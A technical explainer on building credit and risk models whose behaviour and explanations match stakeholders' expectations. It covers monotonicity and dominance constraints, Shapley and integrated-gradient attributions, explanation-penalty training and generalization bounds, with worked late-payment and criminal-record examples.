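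Σ (P₀(k) − P₁(k)) × log(P₀(k)/P₁(k)) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest difference the lender will tolerate. The sum is zero if the groups have identical distributions. For the bank above it is 0.3 × log(0.8/0.5) + (−0.3) × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.42. No choice of signs controls that number. The age rule has the same limitation. An applicant of 70 can get the maximum points for age and still lose out because retirement has reduced her income.

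US credit regulation used to address such outcomes through the "effects test". Under this test, also called disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, dates the wording in Regulation B to 1977. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), from the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the CFPB removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, after roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The amended regulation still covers neutral-looking criteria that a lender uses as proxies to intentionally favour or disadvantage a protected group.

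The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued the CFPB over the rule (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). They contend that the act itself permits disparate-impact claims and that the bureau therefore had no authority to eliminate them. They didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments are scheduled from 29 September into December 2026.

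## Late payments and criminal records: which feature should count more

A bank can use directional constraints to require that a payment 30 days late and a payment 90 days late each raise an applicant's estimated risk, but the model could still add more risk for the 30-day one. Most loan officers would call that a mistake, and a borrower who noticed it could improve their score by paying later. To prevent this, the bank needs a constraint that compares the effects of the two features.

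### Weak and strong orderings

The comparison works by raising each feature in turn by the same amount. Write xβ for the feature that should count for more and xγ for the lesser one, with all other features fixed. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, require that for any increase c > 0,

f(xβ + c, xγ) ≥ f(xβ, xγ + c).

The model must also be monotone in both features. Chen and Ye call the requirement strong pairwise monotonicity if the inequality has to hold from every starting point, and weak pairwise monotonicity if it has to hold only when xβ and xγ start out equal.

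Felonies and misdemeanours are an example of a strong ordering. Whatever is already on someone's record, another felony should raise the estimated chance of reoffending at least as much as another misdemeanour. Likewise, another payment more than 60 days late should raise the estimated risk at least as much as another payment 30 to 59 days late. Moving a payment from the shorter category to the longer one must therefore not lower the estimated risk.

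Recent and old late payments need only the weak ordering. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, explain why using the example of credit inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit. For an applicant with no inquiries, adding a recent one should count at least as much as adding an old one. But they decline to rank five recent inquiries against two recent and three old ones, because the fifth recent inquiry may add little and the mixed record could also be a risky pattern. A strong ordering would force the model to treat the five recent inquiries as at least as risky as the mixed record.

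A developer can test both orderings with the model's slopes, by checking that

∂f/∂xβ − ∂f/∂xγ ≥ 0.

A strong ordering requires this condition to hold at every input, and a weak one requires it only where xβ = xγ. The strong test is exact. The weak test is exact for models that add up the features' effects, but it can miss violations in other models because it checks only small steps from equal values, while the definition also covers larger steps, such as five recent inquiries compared with five old ones. If both features are yes-or-no, the weak and strong orderings are the same.

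*Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) gives time and severity as the two most common reasons for such orderings. The argument from time rests on a norm of forgiveness. The argument from severity rests partly on a factual belief that a more severe event is a stronger sign of future behaviour. Data could refute that belief, but lending data can mislead. In some datasets the default rate doesn't always rise with late payments. Chen and Ye suggested in 2022 that this may be because collection agencies press delinquent borrowers to pay, and because people with the worst records rarely get credit and so rarely appear in the data. Both explanations are plausible, but a developer could use them to defend almost any ordering against almost any data.

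### Dominance constraints

The strong ordering comes from Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, who called it monotonic dominance. They applied it to lattice models, which store the output for each point on a grid and interpolate between the points. For two kinds of late payment, the model is a table of risks. Let θ(a, b) be the entry for a long delays and b short ones. Besides monotonicity in both features, each square of the grid must satisfy

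θ(a, b+1) ≤ ½ [θ(a, b) + θ(a+1, b+1)] ≤ θ(a+1, b).

These inequalities are linear in the table's entries, so the training algorithm can enforce them as hard constraints. After each small batch of data, it moves the entries towards values that satisfy the inequalities, and it makes a longer correction at the end of training.

Permutation importance depends on who applies, while a dominance constraint depends only on the model's shape. If very few applicants have late payments, shuffling that column barely changes the average error, even if each late payment greatly increases an applicant's risk. A stakeholder who wants late payments to "matter more" may therefore get that ranking from one measure but not the other.

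Dominance also depends on units. A long delay and a short delay are easy to compare because they share a unit, but the compliance officer wants late payments to count for more than length of credit history, which is measured differently. Someone has to decide whether one late payment should outweigh a month of missing history or a year. Gupta and colleagues handle this with a scale C, requiring the slope in the first feature to be at least C times the slope in the second. Someone still has to choose C, and the officer has probably never thought about the preference as a ratio.

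Gupta and colleagues found monotonic dominance difficult to use. Their more flexible models first transform each feature separately, and the constraint restricted these transformations too much. They proposed a relaxed version, range dominance, which requires that moving the dominant feature from its minimum to its maximum change the output at least as much as doing the same with the other, whatever the values of the remaining features.

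Dominance constraints sometimes improved predictions. In one experiment, lattice models forecast weekly sales of 811 products from up to ten previous weeks. Without constraints, adding more weeks reduced the error on the training data but increased it on new data. Monotonicity lessened this problem, and requiring recent weeks to dominate older ones lessened it further. In another experiment, the models predicted how often people had installed an app. When Gupta and colleagues trained on family apps and tested on other categories, range dominance reduced the mean squared error from 1.276 with monotonicity alone to 1.250. They had tried several orderings and reported the best, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. With a random split, the differences were within the margin of error.

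### A reward for paying later

Bankers often prefer additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results, because anyone can plot the curves and see what each feature does. A small example by Chen and Ye shows that such a model can fit its data perfectly and still break a strong ordering.

| Payments 60+ days late | Payments 30–59 days late | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
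| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose nobody in the training data has exactly one payment more than 60 days late and one that is less late. The additive model then matches every observed case, so the usual check, comparing its accuracy with that of a more complex model, reveals no problem. For the missing combination, the model adds 0.3 and 0.2 to estimate a risk of 0.5. A borrower with that combination could lower the estimate to 0.4 by delaying the less overdue payment another month, so that both are more than 60 days late. More data may not fix this, because borrowers who understand the rule will avoid the combination that would reveal the problem.

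Range dominance wouldn't prevent the model from rewarding the borrower for waiting either. Over the whole table, long delays raise the additive estimate by up to 0.4 and short delays by up to 0.3, so the model satisfies range dominance.

Monotonic dominance in a lattice, by contrast, is slightly too strict. In the true table, the entry for one short delay is 0.2, which is higher than the average of θ(0, 0) and θ(1, 1), 0.175. A constrained lattice therefore couldn't reproduce the true risks exactly, even though they satisfy the ordering for every whole number of payments. They violate it only at fractions of a late payment, which no applicant has.

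### Why an additive model must ignore the lesser feature

In the table, the second long delay adds only 0.1, while the first short delay adds 0.2. Chen and Ye proved that this kind of flattening can make a strong ordering almost useless in an additive model.

1. In an additive model, f(x) = α + fβ(xβ) + fγ(xγ) + …, so the slope in xβ depends only on xβ, and the slope in xγ depends only on xγ.
2. A strong ordering requires the slope in xβ to be at least the slope in xγ at every input. Since the two features can take any combination of values, the lowest slope of fβ must be at least the highest slope of fγ.
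3. If the slope of fβ is zero at any value, the highest slope of fγ can be at most zero.
4. Monotonicity requires the slope of fγ never to be negative. It is therefore zero everywhere, and the lesser feature has no effect on the output.

A curve that flattens without becoming completely flat causes a milder version of the problem. If the fifth felony adds only 0.02 to a risk score, no misdemeanour, including the first, can add more than about 0.02. Gupta and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that, in an additive model, the curve for the feature that should count more must be steeper at its flattest point than the other feature's curve is at its steepest.

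So a stakeholder who wants felonies always to count for more than misdemeanours may not be able to use a simple model. Chen and Ye see this as a reason to let the features interact even when the data show no need for it.

However, the conflict disappears if the bank accepts that the fifth late payment adds as many points as the first. A linear scorecard can then satisfy a strong ordering by giving the larger coefficient to the feature that should count more.

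It also depends on how the bank records the features. Suppose it counts all late payments (T) and, separately, those of 60 days or more (S), and models the risk as g(T) + h(S), where neither function decreases. When a short delay becomes a long one, T stays the same and S rises by one, so the estimate can't fall, even where both curves are flat. In the example, g(1) = 0.2, g(2) = 0.3 and h(1) = h(2) = 0.1 reproduce all five observed risks. The missing combination gets 0.4, the same as two long delays, so the borrower gains nothing by waiting. Such a model can't represent every interaction, and Chen and Ye didn't test one in their experiments. But it is still additive, so a bank could try it before giving up on a simple model.

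### Grouped additive networks

Chen and Ye instead proposed "monotonic groves of neural additive models". A neural additive model uses a small neural network to learn each feature's curve. In the grouped version, features with a strong ordering between them share one network, which can represent their interactions, and the other features keep their own. If P is the set of separate features and Q the set of groups, the model is

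f(x) = α + Σ fₚ(xₚ) over P + Σ f_q(x_q) over Q.

Training minimises the prediction error plus three penalties, for violations of single-feature monotonicity, weak orderings and strong orderings. Each penalty sums the squares of the negative slopes, or of the slope differences with the wrong sign, over an evenly spaced grid of inputs. The developer starts with no penalty, then repeatedly increases the penalties' weights and retrains until the violations disappear. This does not guarantee that there are no violations between grid points, but with only a few kinds of late payment, the developer can check every combination of whole numbers.

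Chen and Ye compared this model with an unrestricted neural network, an ordinary additive network and an additive network with weak orderings. The four models had very close AUCs.

| Data | Unrestricted network | Additive network | Additive, weak orderings | Grouped, strong orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.717 | 0.719 |
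| Heart failure | 0.870 | 0.898 | same as grouped | 0.906 |

These figures suggest that the orderings reduced accuracy very little, if at all, but Chen and Ye reported no confidence intervals. The heart data include only 299 patients, about 75 of them in the test set. The error rates of 20.3%, 18.9% and 17.6% correspond to roughly 15, 14 and 13 misclassified patients, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. In that experiment, anaemia, high blood pressure and diabetes had to count for more than smoking. All four are yes-or-no features, so they needed no grouping. The unconstrained additive network had associated high blood pressure and diabetes with better survival. A cardiologist might want a medical source for ranking smoking last, but Chen and Ye cite none.

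On the credit data, the additive network with weak orderings still rewarded later payment. It gave a score of 3.9 to an applicant with one late payment in each of three categories (30–59, 60–89 and 90 or more days), but only 3.4 if the shortest delay moved into the middle category. The grouped network scored the same two records 3.1 and 3.2, correctly giving the higher score to the record with the longer delay.

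Chen and Ye wanted a payment 60 to 89 days late to count "much more seriously" than one 30 to 59 days late. But when no payment is 90 or more days late, the grouped network adds 1.7 for one payment of either kind and 2.3 for two in any combination. The weakly ordered network adds 0.8 for one payment 30 to 59 days late and 1.4 for one 60 to 89 days late. The formal constraint allows both kinds to count equally, so the grouped network satisfies it while losing most of the distinction that motivated it. A stakeholder who wants a minimum difference has to include it in the constraint.

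The criminal-justice results have a similar problem. The COMPAS data cover 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 45% of whom committed another crime within two years. The two ordered features are counts of juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges, capped at three. The models' contributions to the log-odds of reoffending, for some of the possible records, were:

| Juvenile charges | Additive network | Additive, weak ordering | Grouped, strong ordering |
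|---|---|---|---|
| 1 misdemeanour | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 1 felony | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2 misdemeanours | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 1 of each | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 2 felonies | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 3 misdemeanours | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 felonies | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Both additive networks give a higher score to someone with one charge of each kind than to someone with two felony charges. The grouped network scores the two felony charges higher, but only by 0.01. It also gives three misdemeanour charges 0.55, almost as much as three felony charges and well above the additive network's 0.33. A score of 0.55 multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.7, and 0.33 multiplies them by about 1.4. A defendant with only misdemeanour charges would have reason to object to a model that its developers chose because it gives felonies more weight. The requirement that felonies count more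 doesn't explain these high scores, since it sets no minimum for what misdemeanours add. They may result from sparse data or from the network's small size of two hidden units.

Chen and Ye also suggest that someone with a felony might commit another felony instead of a misdemeanour to get a lower risk score. Gaming the score in this way is far-fetched for juvenile charges, but it is a reasonable worry with borrowers. The fairness argument, that a worse record shouldn't get a better score, doesn't depend on anyone gaming the model.

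If two stakeholders want opposite strong orderings, a model can satisfy both only if

f(xβ + c, xγ) = f(xβ, xγ + c)

everywhere, which means that the output depends only on the total, xβ + xγ. This compromise is milder than the one for opposite signs, where the disputed feature could have no effect at all. Both features still count, and the model just can't distinguish between them. Without meaning to, the grouped credit network came close to this for the two shorter kinds of delay.

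### Whether explanations keep the order

A model can satisfy an ordering while its explanation seems to break it. Chen tested for this by dividing each feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline, which for late payments gives the average contribution per late payment. If the model obeys a strong ordering and both features are above their baselines, the feature that should count more should have the larger average. Chen proved that integrated gradients always meets this requirement. Baseline Shapley meets it for a weak ordering, when the two features have equal values and the baseline is zero, but can fail it for a strong ordering.

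Chen's example of a failure uses the risk score

f(x₁, x₂) = log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂),

where x₁ counts long delays and x₂ short ones. The score obeys the strong ordering, and each extra payment adds less than the one before. Take an applicant with four long delays and one short one, and a baseline of zero. The model's outputs are 0 with neither feature, 3.71 with only the long delays, 2.30 with only the short one, and 3.91 with both. The Shapley values are

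long delays: ½ [(3.71 − 0) + (3.91 − 2.30)] ≈ 2.66

short delay: ½ [(2.30 − 0) + (3.91 − 3.71)] ≈ 1.25.

The four long delays get about 0.67 each, and the single short delay gets 1.25. An applicant could conclude that short delays are nearly twice as serious, which is false for every input to the model.

The cause is the order in which Shapley's method adds the features. In half of the orderings, the short delay comes first, where the curve is steepest. The method always adds the four long delays as a group, so their average includes the flatter part of the curve. Integrated gradients raises both features gradually and in proportion, so they share the steep and flat parts. It gives 0.72 to the short delay and 3.19 to the long delays, or 0.80 per long delay.

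This can also happen with a model trained on real data. Chen found that, in a grouped network for the Give Me Some Credit data that obeyed the ordering, Shapley values failed to preserve the order for an applicant with two payments 90 or more days late and one 60 to 89 days late, but integrated gradients preserved it. Integrated gradients is therefore also a better test of a model. If it gives a smaller average to the feature that should count more, the model must break the strong ordering somewhere, while the same result from Shapley values could be an artefact of the method.

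Integrated gradients has a different weakness. If a feature can only raise the output, raising it should never lower its attribution. Chen calls this demand individual monotonicity, and Baseline Shapley always satisfies it. For f = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) with x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, raising x₁ from 1 to 3 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75. Its integrated gradients attribution falls from 0.25 to about 0.19, while its Shapley value rises from 0.25 to about 0.38. A bank that uses integrated gradients might therefore tell a customer who has made more late payments that late payments now contribute less to their risk.

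Neither method reliably reveals a faulty model. In an unconstrained network that Chen tested, an extra payment 30 to 59 days late reduced the estimated probability of default by 0.015. Both methods still gave that feature a positive attribution, and its Shapley value went up.

### Explaining late payments as a group

A bank could also explain all late payments together, but Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) found in *Why Groups Matter* that adding up the separate attributions can give the wrong result. In their example, the estimated risk is σ(−10 + 5x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), where σ converts a score into a probability, x₁ counts short delays, x₂ counts long ones, and x₃ is a feature that lowers risk. One applicant has three short and three long delays. Another has six long delays, which is worse, and both have x₃ = 2. Yet the combined attribution of the late payments falls from 1.25 for the first applicant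 to 1.00 for the second with Shapley values, and from 1.80 to 1.50 with integrated gradients.

The Shapley calculation attributes more to the first applicant's late payments than to the second's because the predicted risk is already almost 1 for both. For the first applicant, the protective feature offsets part of the record when only some of the late payments are present, so it gets an attribution of −0.25. The attributions must add up to about 1, so the late payments get 1.25. The second applicant's six long delays outweigh the protective feature, so it gets about zero and the late payments get 1.00.

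The remedy is to calculate a Shapley value with all the late payments as a single player. This value rounds to 1.00 for both applicants. Chen and colleagues proved that a worse payment record never lowers the group's attribution with this method. The Owen value then divides that attribution among the group's members. On the credit data, changing one 30-day delay to a 60-day delay lowered the group's attribution with both ordinary methods but not with Owen values.

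With grouping, the explanation also no longer depends on how the bank records late payments. Without grouping, in another of their examples, the late payments' share of the prediction rises from about a half to two thirds if the bank counts total and long delays instead of short and long ones, although the two models give identical predictions. The recoding that fixes an additive model can therefore change its ordinary Shapley explanation. The guarantee for groups covers only the group's total, so it doesn't ensure that a long delay gets more than a short one within the group.

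### Orderings in financial text

Chen and Guo extended the pairwise requirement to language models, where the features are words or passages. Words have no natural unit, so they compare total attributions. Suppose that, whatever the rest of the text, using the applicant's value for feature α and the baseline for β gives at least as high an output as the reverse. Then α's attribution must be at least as large as β's. Baseline Shapley always satisfies this requirement. With two features, the reason is simple, because the difference between their Shapley values is exactly

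f(α actual, β baseline) − f(α baseline, β actual).

This is consistent with Chen's earlier failure. In the late-payment example, the difference is 3.71 − 2.30 = 1.41, and the four long delays get the larger total but less per payment. An applicant who asks what contributed most to a refusal needs the totals, while one who asks which kind of delay to avoid needs a per-payment comparison, for which Shapley values can be misleading. *Explaining Risks* (2025) also lists pairwise monotonicity among the properties that Baseline Shapley preserves.

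The guarantee covers comparing two features in one model, or the same feature in two models. It doesn't cover comparing different features in different models, so a regulator couldn't use it to compare the weight of late payments at one bank with the weight of credit history at another.

Chen and Guo's examples are less convincing than their proofs. In a sentence about Tesla, they report scores of 0.12 for "gross margin" and 0.04 for "earnings", and attribute the difference to Tesla's rapid growth and heavy investment. But they report no scores for the alternative sentences that would show whether the model satisfies the ordering in every context. They found a business reason for the ranking after seeing it, and could probably have found one for the opposite ranking too.

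Chen and Guo also had ChatGPT-5.2 rate the risks described in Silicon Valley Bank's last annual report before its collapse in 2023. Over 30 runs, credit risks received an average attribution of 4.04 out of 10, and market and liquidity risks 2.75. The average total was 10, the maximum, which may partly reflect accounts of the collapse in ChatGPT's training data. Chen and Guo call these attributions reasonable, although they say the collapse was largely due to client concentration, rising interest rates and a lack of liquidity. Someone who knows that history might expect market and liquidity risks to come first. Shapley's axioms can't settle which ranking is better, because they only constrain how an explanation reflects the model's outputs.

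## Training neural networks to give the expected explanation

Chen and Ye's grouped networks learned to rank felonies above misdemeanours because their training penalised slopes that broke the order. Penalties work for many other expectations too. Training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are on the training data. A developer can add a penalty that measures how far the network's explanations are from the ones a stakeholder expects, so that training reduces the sum of the two. Such a penalty is a soft constraint, unlike the limits in boosted trees.

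### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, started from the expectation that certain inputs should not matter. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) credits them with the first attempt to control a model's explanations during training. An expert sets A(n, d) to 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to case n, and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

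−Σ log p(yₙ) + λ₁ Σ [ A(n, d) × ∂/∂x(n, d) Σₖ log pₖ ]² + λ₂ Σ θ².

The first term is small when the network gives a high probability to the true outcome yₙ. The second takes the slope of the log-probabilities of all possible outcomes k with respect to each marked input, squares it, and adds up the results. The third is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ.

Suppose a bank expects the branch where someone applied to have no effect on their estimated risk of default, but its network raises the log-odds of default by 0.5 for applicants at the city branch. With two outcomes, the slope in the brackets is (1 − 2p) times the slope of the log-odds, where p is the estimated risk. For an applicant who repaid and whose estimated risk was 0.2, the prediction loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22. The slope is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so with λ₁ = 10 the penalty is 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 and the total is 1.12. If the branch's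 effect on the log-odds falls to 0.1 and the applicant's estimated risk rises to 0.3, the prediction loss rises to 0.36, but the penalty falls to 0.02. The second version therefore has a lower total, which is what training minimizes.

When the estimated risk is exactly 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p in the formula is zero, so the penalty disappears however heavily the branch counts. The network has to learn from other applicants how to treat borderline ones. Ross and colleagues used the sum over outcomes because it gave slightly more stable results than the predicted outcome alone.

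The training method penalises the slope of the network's output with respect to inputs that experts have marked as irrelevant. It doesn't reward slopes on relevant inputs, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be. The constraint is soft because the experts' marks may be imprecise.

To test the method, the researchers added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. Its shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy was 96%, the same as on digits without squares. In another test, the researchers added four measurements of iris flowers to breast cancer records. Removing the flower measurements lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, but hardly changed it if they had penalised the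 network for using those measurements in training.

Ross and colleagues had planted the misleading inputs in both experiments and could mark them perfectly, but λ₁ was still awkward to choose. Developers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading pattern, the network that exploits it will score higher. Ross and colleagues recommended increasing λ₁ until the prediction loss and the penalty are about equal.

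### Coloured patches on skin images

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) tried the idea on a shortcut already present in the data. In a collection of 21,654 images of skin lesions, about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contained a coloured patch, so a network could learn that a patch means no cancer.

They replaced the slope with contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into a part β due to a chosen group of inputs and a part due to everything else. Their penalty is λ Σ |β − target|, with a target of zero for the patches. Because the method scores groups of inputs, it can also penalise combinations of pixels, and it avoids the costly step of computing slopes of slopes. On test images without patches, averaged over three runs, the results were:

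| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, images with patches left out of training | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

(F1 balances missed cancers against false alarms, and higher is better.)

The decomposition penalty did best, but leaving out the images with patches gave about half the improvement without any new method. The gradient penalty's poor result may be partly due to limited tuning, since memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and kept them from trying more settings.

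Rieger and colleagues marked the patches with a program that looked for regions whose colour differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. On darker skin, the same rule might mark the skin itself as irrelevant. The researchers warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model. An automatic rule can introduce such errors even when no expert has made a mistake.

### Expectations about how attributions relate

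A slope describes only how the estimate changes very close to a case. Suppose the bank's network estimates a risk of 0.2 at the country branch and 0.6 at the city branch, but is flat near the input values for both branches. The slope and the gradient penalty are then zero for every applicant, even though the branch changes the estimate by 0.4.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, addressed this with expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baselines:

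φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

where x′ is a random case from the data and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The path from one branch to the other crosses the jump, so the branch gets a non-zero attribution. One random draw per case at each training step is enough, which keeps the method affordable. Erion and colleagues also dispute a comparison by Rieger and colleagues that made it look slow, which they attribute to errors in reimplementing it.

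They call a penalty on attributions an attribution prior. Theirs need no target for any particular feature:

- The smoothness prior adds up |φᵢ − φⱼ| over neighbouring pixels, so that neighbours count about equally.
- The graph prior adds up Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)², where φ̄ is a feature's average absolute attribution and Wᵢⱼ says how closely two features are related.
- The sparsity prior is −2G, where G is the Gini coefficient of the average attributions. It rewards a network for relying on few features.

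On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the smoothness prior more than doubled accuracy on very noisy images but reduced it from 0.93 to 0.85 on clean ones. Erion and colleagues had allowed accuracy to fall by up to 10% when choosing λ. With a limit of 1%, the gain in robustness was modest.

The graph prior gave more convincing results. It encouraged a network to treat related genes alike when using gene activity to predict how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs. This network predicted the responses significantly better than an ordinary one. The improvement disappeared when the graph was randomised, so the biological knowledge probably caused it. In a third experiment, the sparsity prior improved predictions of ten-year survival with only 100 training patients, across 200 random samples.

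*Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* (Weinberger, Janizek and Lee, 2019) removes the expert almost entirely. A second network learns to predict how important each gene should be from facts about the gene, such as whether it regulates others, and the main network is penalised for departing from that prediction. The mean squared error on leukaemia drug response was 0.786, compared with 0.838 for the best ordinary network, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.07. The error was 0.915 when random noise replaced the facts.

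### The formal definition

These experiments don't explain when an expected explanation should improve a model. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, developed a theory. Let g(h, x) be the explanation of model h's output for case x, and let C(x) be the set of explanations that the stakeholder would accept for that case. The model satisfies the constraint if

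g(h, x) ∈ C(x) for every x.

If g gives the model's slopes v, the bank's expectations become

late payments should raise risk: C(x) = { v : v(late) ≥ 0 }

late payments should outrank credit history: C(x) = { v : |v(late)| ≥ |v(history)| }

the branch should not matter: C(x) = { v : v(branch) = 0 }.

The ranking still depends on the units of the two features, as it did for dominance constraints.

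The method also uses a violation score φ(h, x) (not an attribution), which is zero when the model complies. For the first expectation, the score could be max(0, −v(late)), so a slope of −0.02 scores 0.02. Pukdee and colleagues then consider all models whose average violation over new cases is at most τ, and call them CE models.

The average violation can be small even when some applicants have much larger ones. A model with a violation of 0.1 for one applicant in ten and zero for everyone else has an average violation of 0.01. The constraint allows all of those applicants to belong to the same group.

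### How a constraint saves data

A constraint can improve predictions by leaving fewer models to choose from. The relevant measure is Rademacher complexity, Rₙ(H), which says how well the models in a class H can fit n cases labelled by coin tosses. A class that fits random labels easily can also mistake chance patterns for real ones. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the complying model with the fewest training errors satisfies

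err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2Rₙ(H′) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n).

Here H′ contains the models that satisfy the constraint to within a tolerance slightly above τ, and h* is the best model that satisfies it to within one slightly below τ. These small margins account for checking the constraint on only a sample. Without the constraint, the bound has nearly the same form, with the full class H replacing H′ and the best model in H replacing h*.

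In a linear model, the slopes are simply the weights. Pukdee and colleagues assume that someone knows the direction of a good weight vector to within an angle τ, and that the data are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The usual complexity bound is then multiplied by

p sin τ + (1 − p)/2, where p = erf(√d sin τ / √2).

With 100 features and an angle of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), this factor is 0.21. Complexity is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so about a twentieth of the labelled data would give the same complexity term.

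Directional expectations contain much less information. In the same setting, fixing the sign of one weight out of 100 rules out half of the models but lowers the complexity by only about 0.25%. Fixing all 100 signs lowers it by about 30%, which helps roughly as much as doubling the labelled data. So even if a loan officer is right about late payments, that constraint alone is unlikely to improve accuracy much.

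For a two-layer network with m hidden units, the constraint requires the slopes to stay within τ of a reference network's almost everywhere. Each unit is inactive on one side of a boundary and adds a constant slope on the other. If a unit's boundary differs from that of every unit in the reference network, its whole weight appears as a discrepancy in some region, so the weight must be below τ. A unit with a larger weight must share a boundary with a reference unit and have nearly the same weight. The resulting bound is 3τmC/√n, compared with the usual 2BC/√n, where B limits the total size of the output weights and C the typical size of the inputs. The constraint improves the bound if τ is below 2B/(3m). With B = 10 and m = 20, the slopes would have to match to within 0.33, and someone who knew them that precisely would already have most of the model.

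### When the expectation is wrong

Training a network to match a false expectation excludes the best models, so err(h*), the lowest error among the models still allowed, rises. The constraint also reduces the complexity term in the generalization bound, so it can still help when data are scarce.

Suppose the best model errs on 10% of applicants and the best complying model on 13%. Suppose also that the complexity is 2/√n without the constraint and 1/√n with it. Leaving out the last term, which is almost the same in both cases, the bounds are:

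| Labelled applicants | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4,444 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

These are upper limits, so the actual errors may cross at a different point or not at all. But the constraint's benefit shrinks as data accumulate, while the three percentage points remain. A large bank should therefore drop the constraint if it is based on a belief. If it is based on a norm, the bank should accept the three points as a consequence of keeping it.

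Making τ too small can also rule out every good model, because even the best one may violate the expectation slightly, for instance when the explanations are noisy.

### Compliance on new applicants

A network can satisfy a constraint for every applicant in the training data and violate it for others, just as Chen and Ye's networks could violate theirs between grid points. If λ is small, the network may not satisfy the constraint even on the training data, because a small violation can reduce the prediction loss by more than it increases the weighted penalty.

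The theory puts a number on the first problem. Suppose φ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the model complies for all k applicants that the bank checked. With 95% probability, the share of violations among new applicants is at most

2Rₖ(G) + √(ln 80 / 2k),

where G is the set of violation patterns that the models can produce. For 150 applicants the second term is 0.12, and for 10,000 it is 0.015. The first term can be so large for a flexible network that the bound promises nothing.

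How the stakeholder stated the expectation also matters. A developer can check the rule "late payments should never lower the risk" for any applicant, including invented ones. An expert who marks the background in 150 photographs gives no rule for the next photograph, so the developer can generalise from the marks only by assuming that they follow a learnable pattern.

When there is a rule, the developer can apply the penalty at points chosen in advance. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, constrained a network's partial dependence, which is its average prediction when a feature is set to the same value for everyone. On an artificial problem with only 50 training cases, a penalty applied at evenly spaced feature values, based only on the general shape of the correct response, gave better predictions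 than one that used the exact response but only at values found in the data. However, a correct average doesn't guarantee the right direction for each person, since the average can rise with late payments while some applicants' estimates fall.

Pukdee and colleagues proposed a different way to train. They call the usual sum of prediction loss and penalty an augmented Lagrangian objective. When the violation score depends on slopes, its gradients took 2.5 times as long to compute as those of the prediction loss, and the usual method needs both at every step. Their variational method separates the two tasks and alternates between them:

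1. Find a "teacher" model that gives nearly the same predictions as the current network on unlabelled cases but has an average violation of about τ or less.
2. Retrain the network on the labelled cases and on the teacher's predictions for the unlabelled ones.

One test used artificial data and two-layer networks, with 1,000 unlabelled cases and 20 with known slopes. The variational method had the lowest error when labels were scarce, and its slopes on new cases were closer to the correct ones than the penalised network's. On YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, the expected explanations came from crude rules, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a good review, and the variational method still did best in most settings. The constraint isn't the only reason it did better, because it also learns from unlabelled cases, which the ordinary penalty doesn't use. On the artificial data, a network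 that learned from its own predictions on unlabelled cases, without any constraint, was as accurate as the variational method once there were enough labels.

### Forbidden information through correlated inputs

Suppose a bank marks age as irrelevant, and the trained network has a slope of exactly zero in age. In the bank's records, being over 40 lowers the risk of default by 0.10, and length of credit history has no effect of its own. But 90% of applicants with long histories are over 40, compared with 20% of those with short ones. A long history therefore predicts a risk that is lower by

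0.10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.07.

The network will learn to give lower risk scores to applicants with long histories. It avoids the penalty and age never appears in its explanations, but young applicants still get higher risk scores because they are young.

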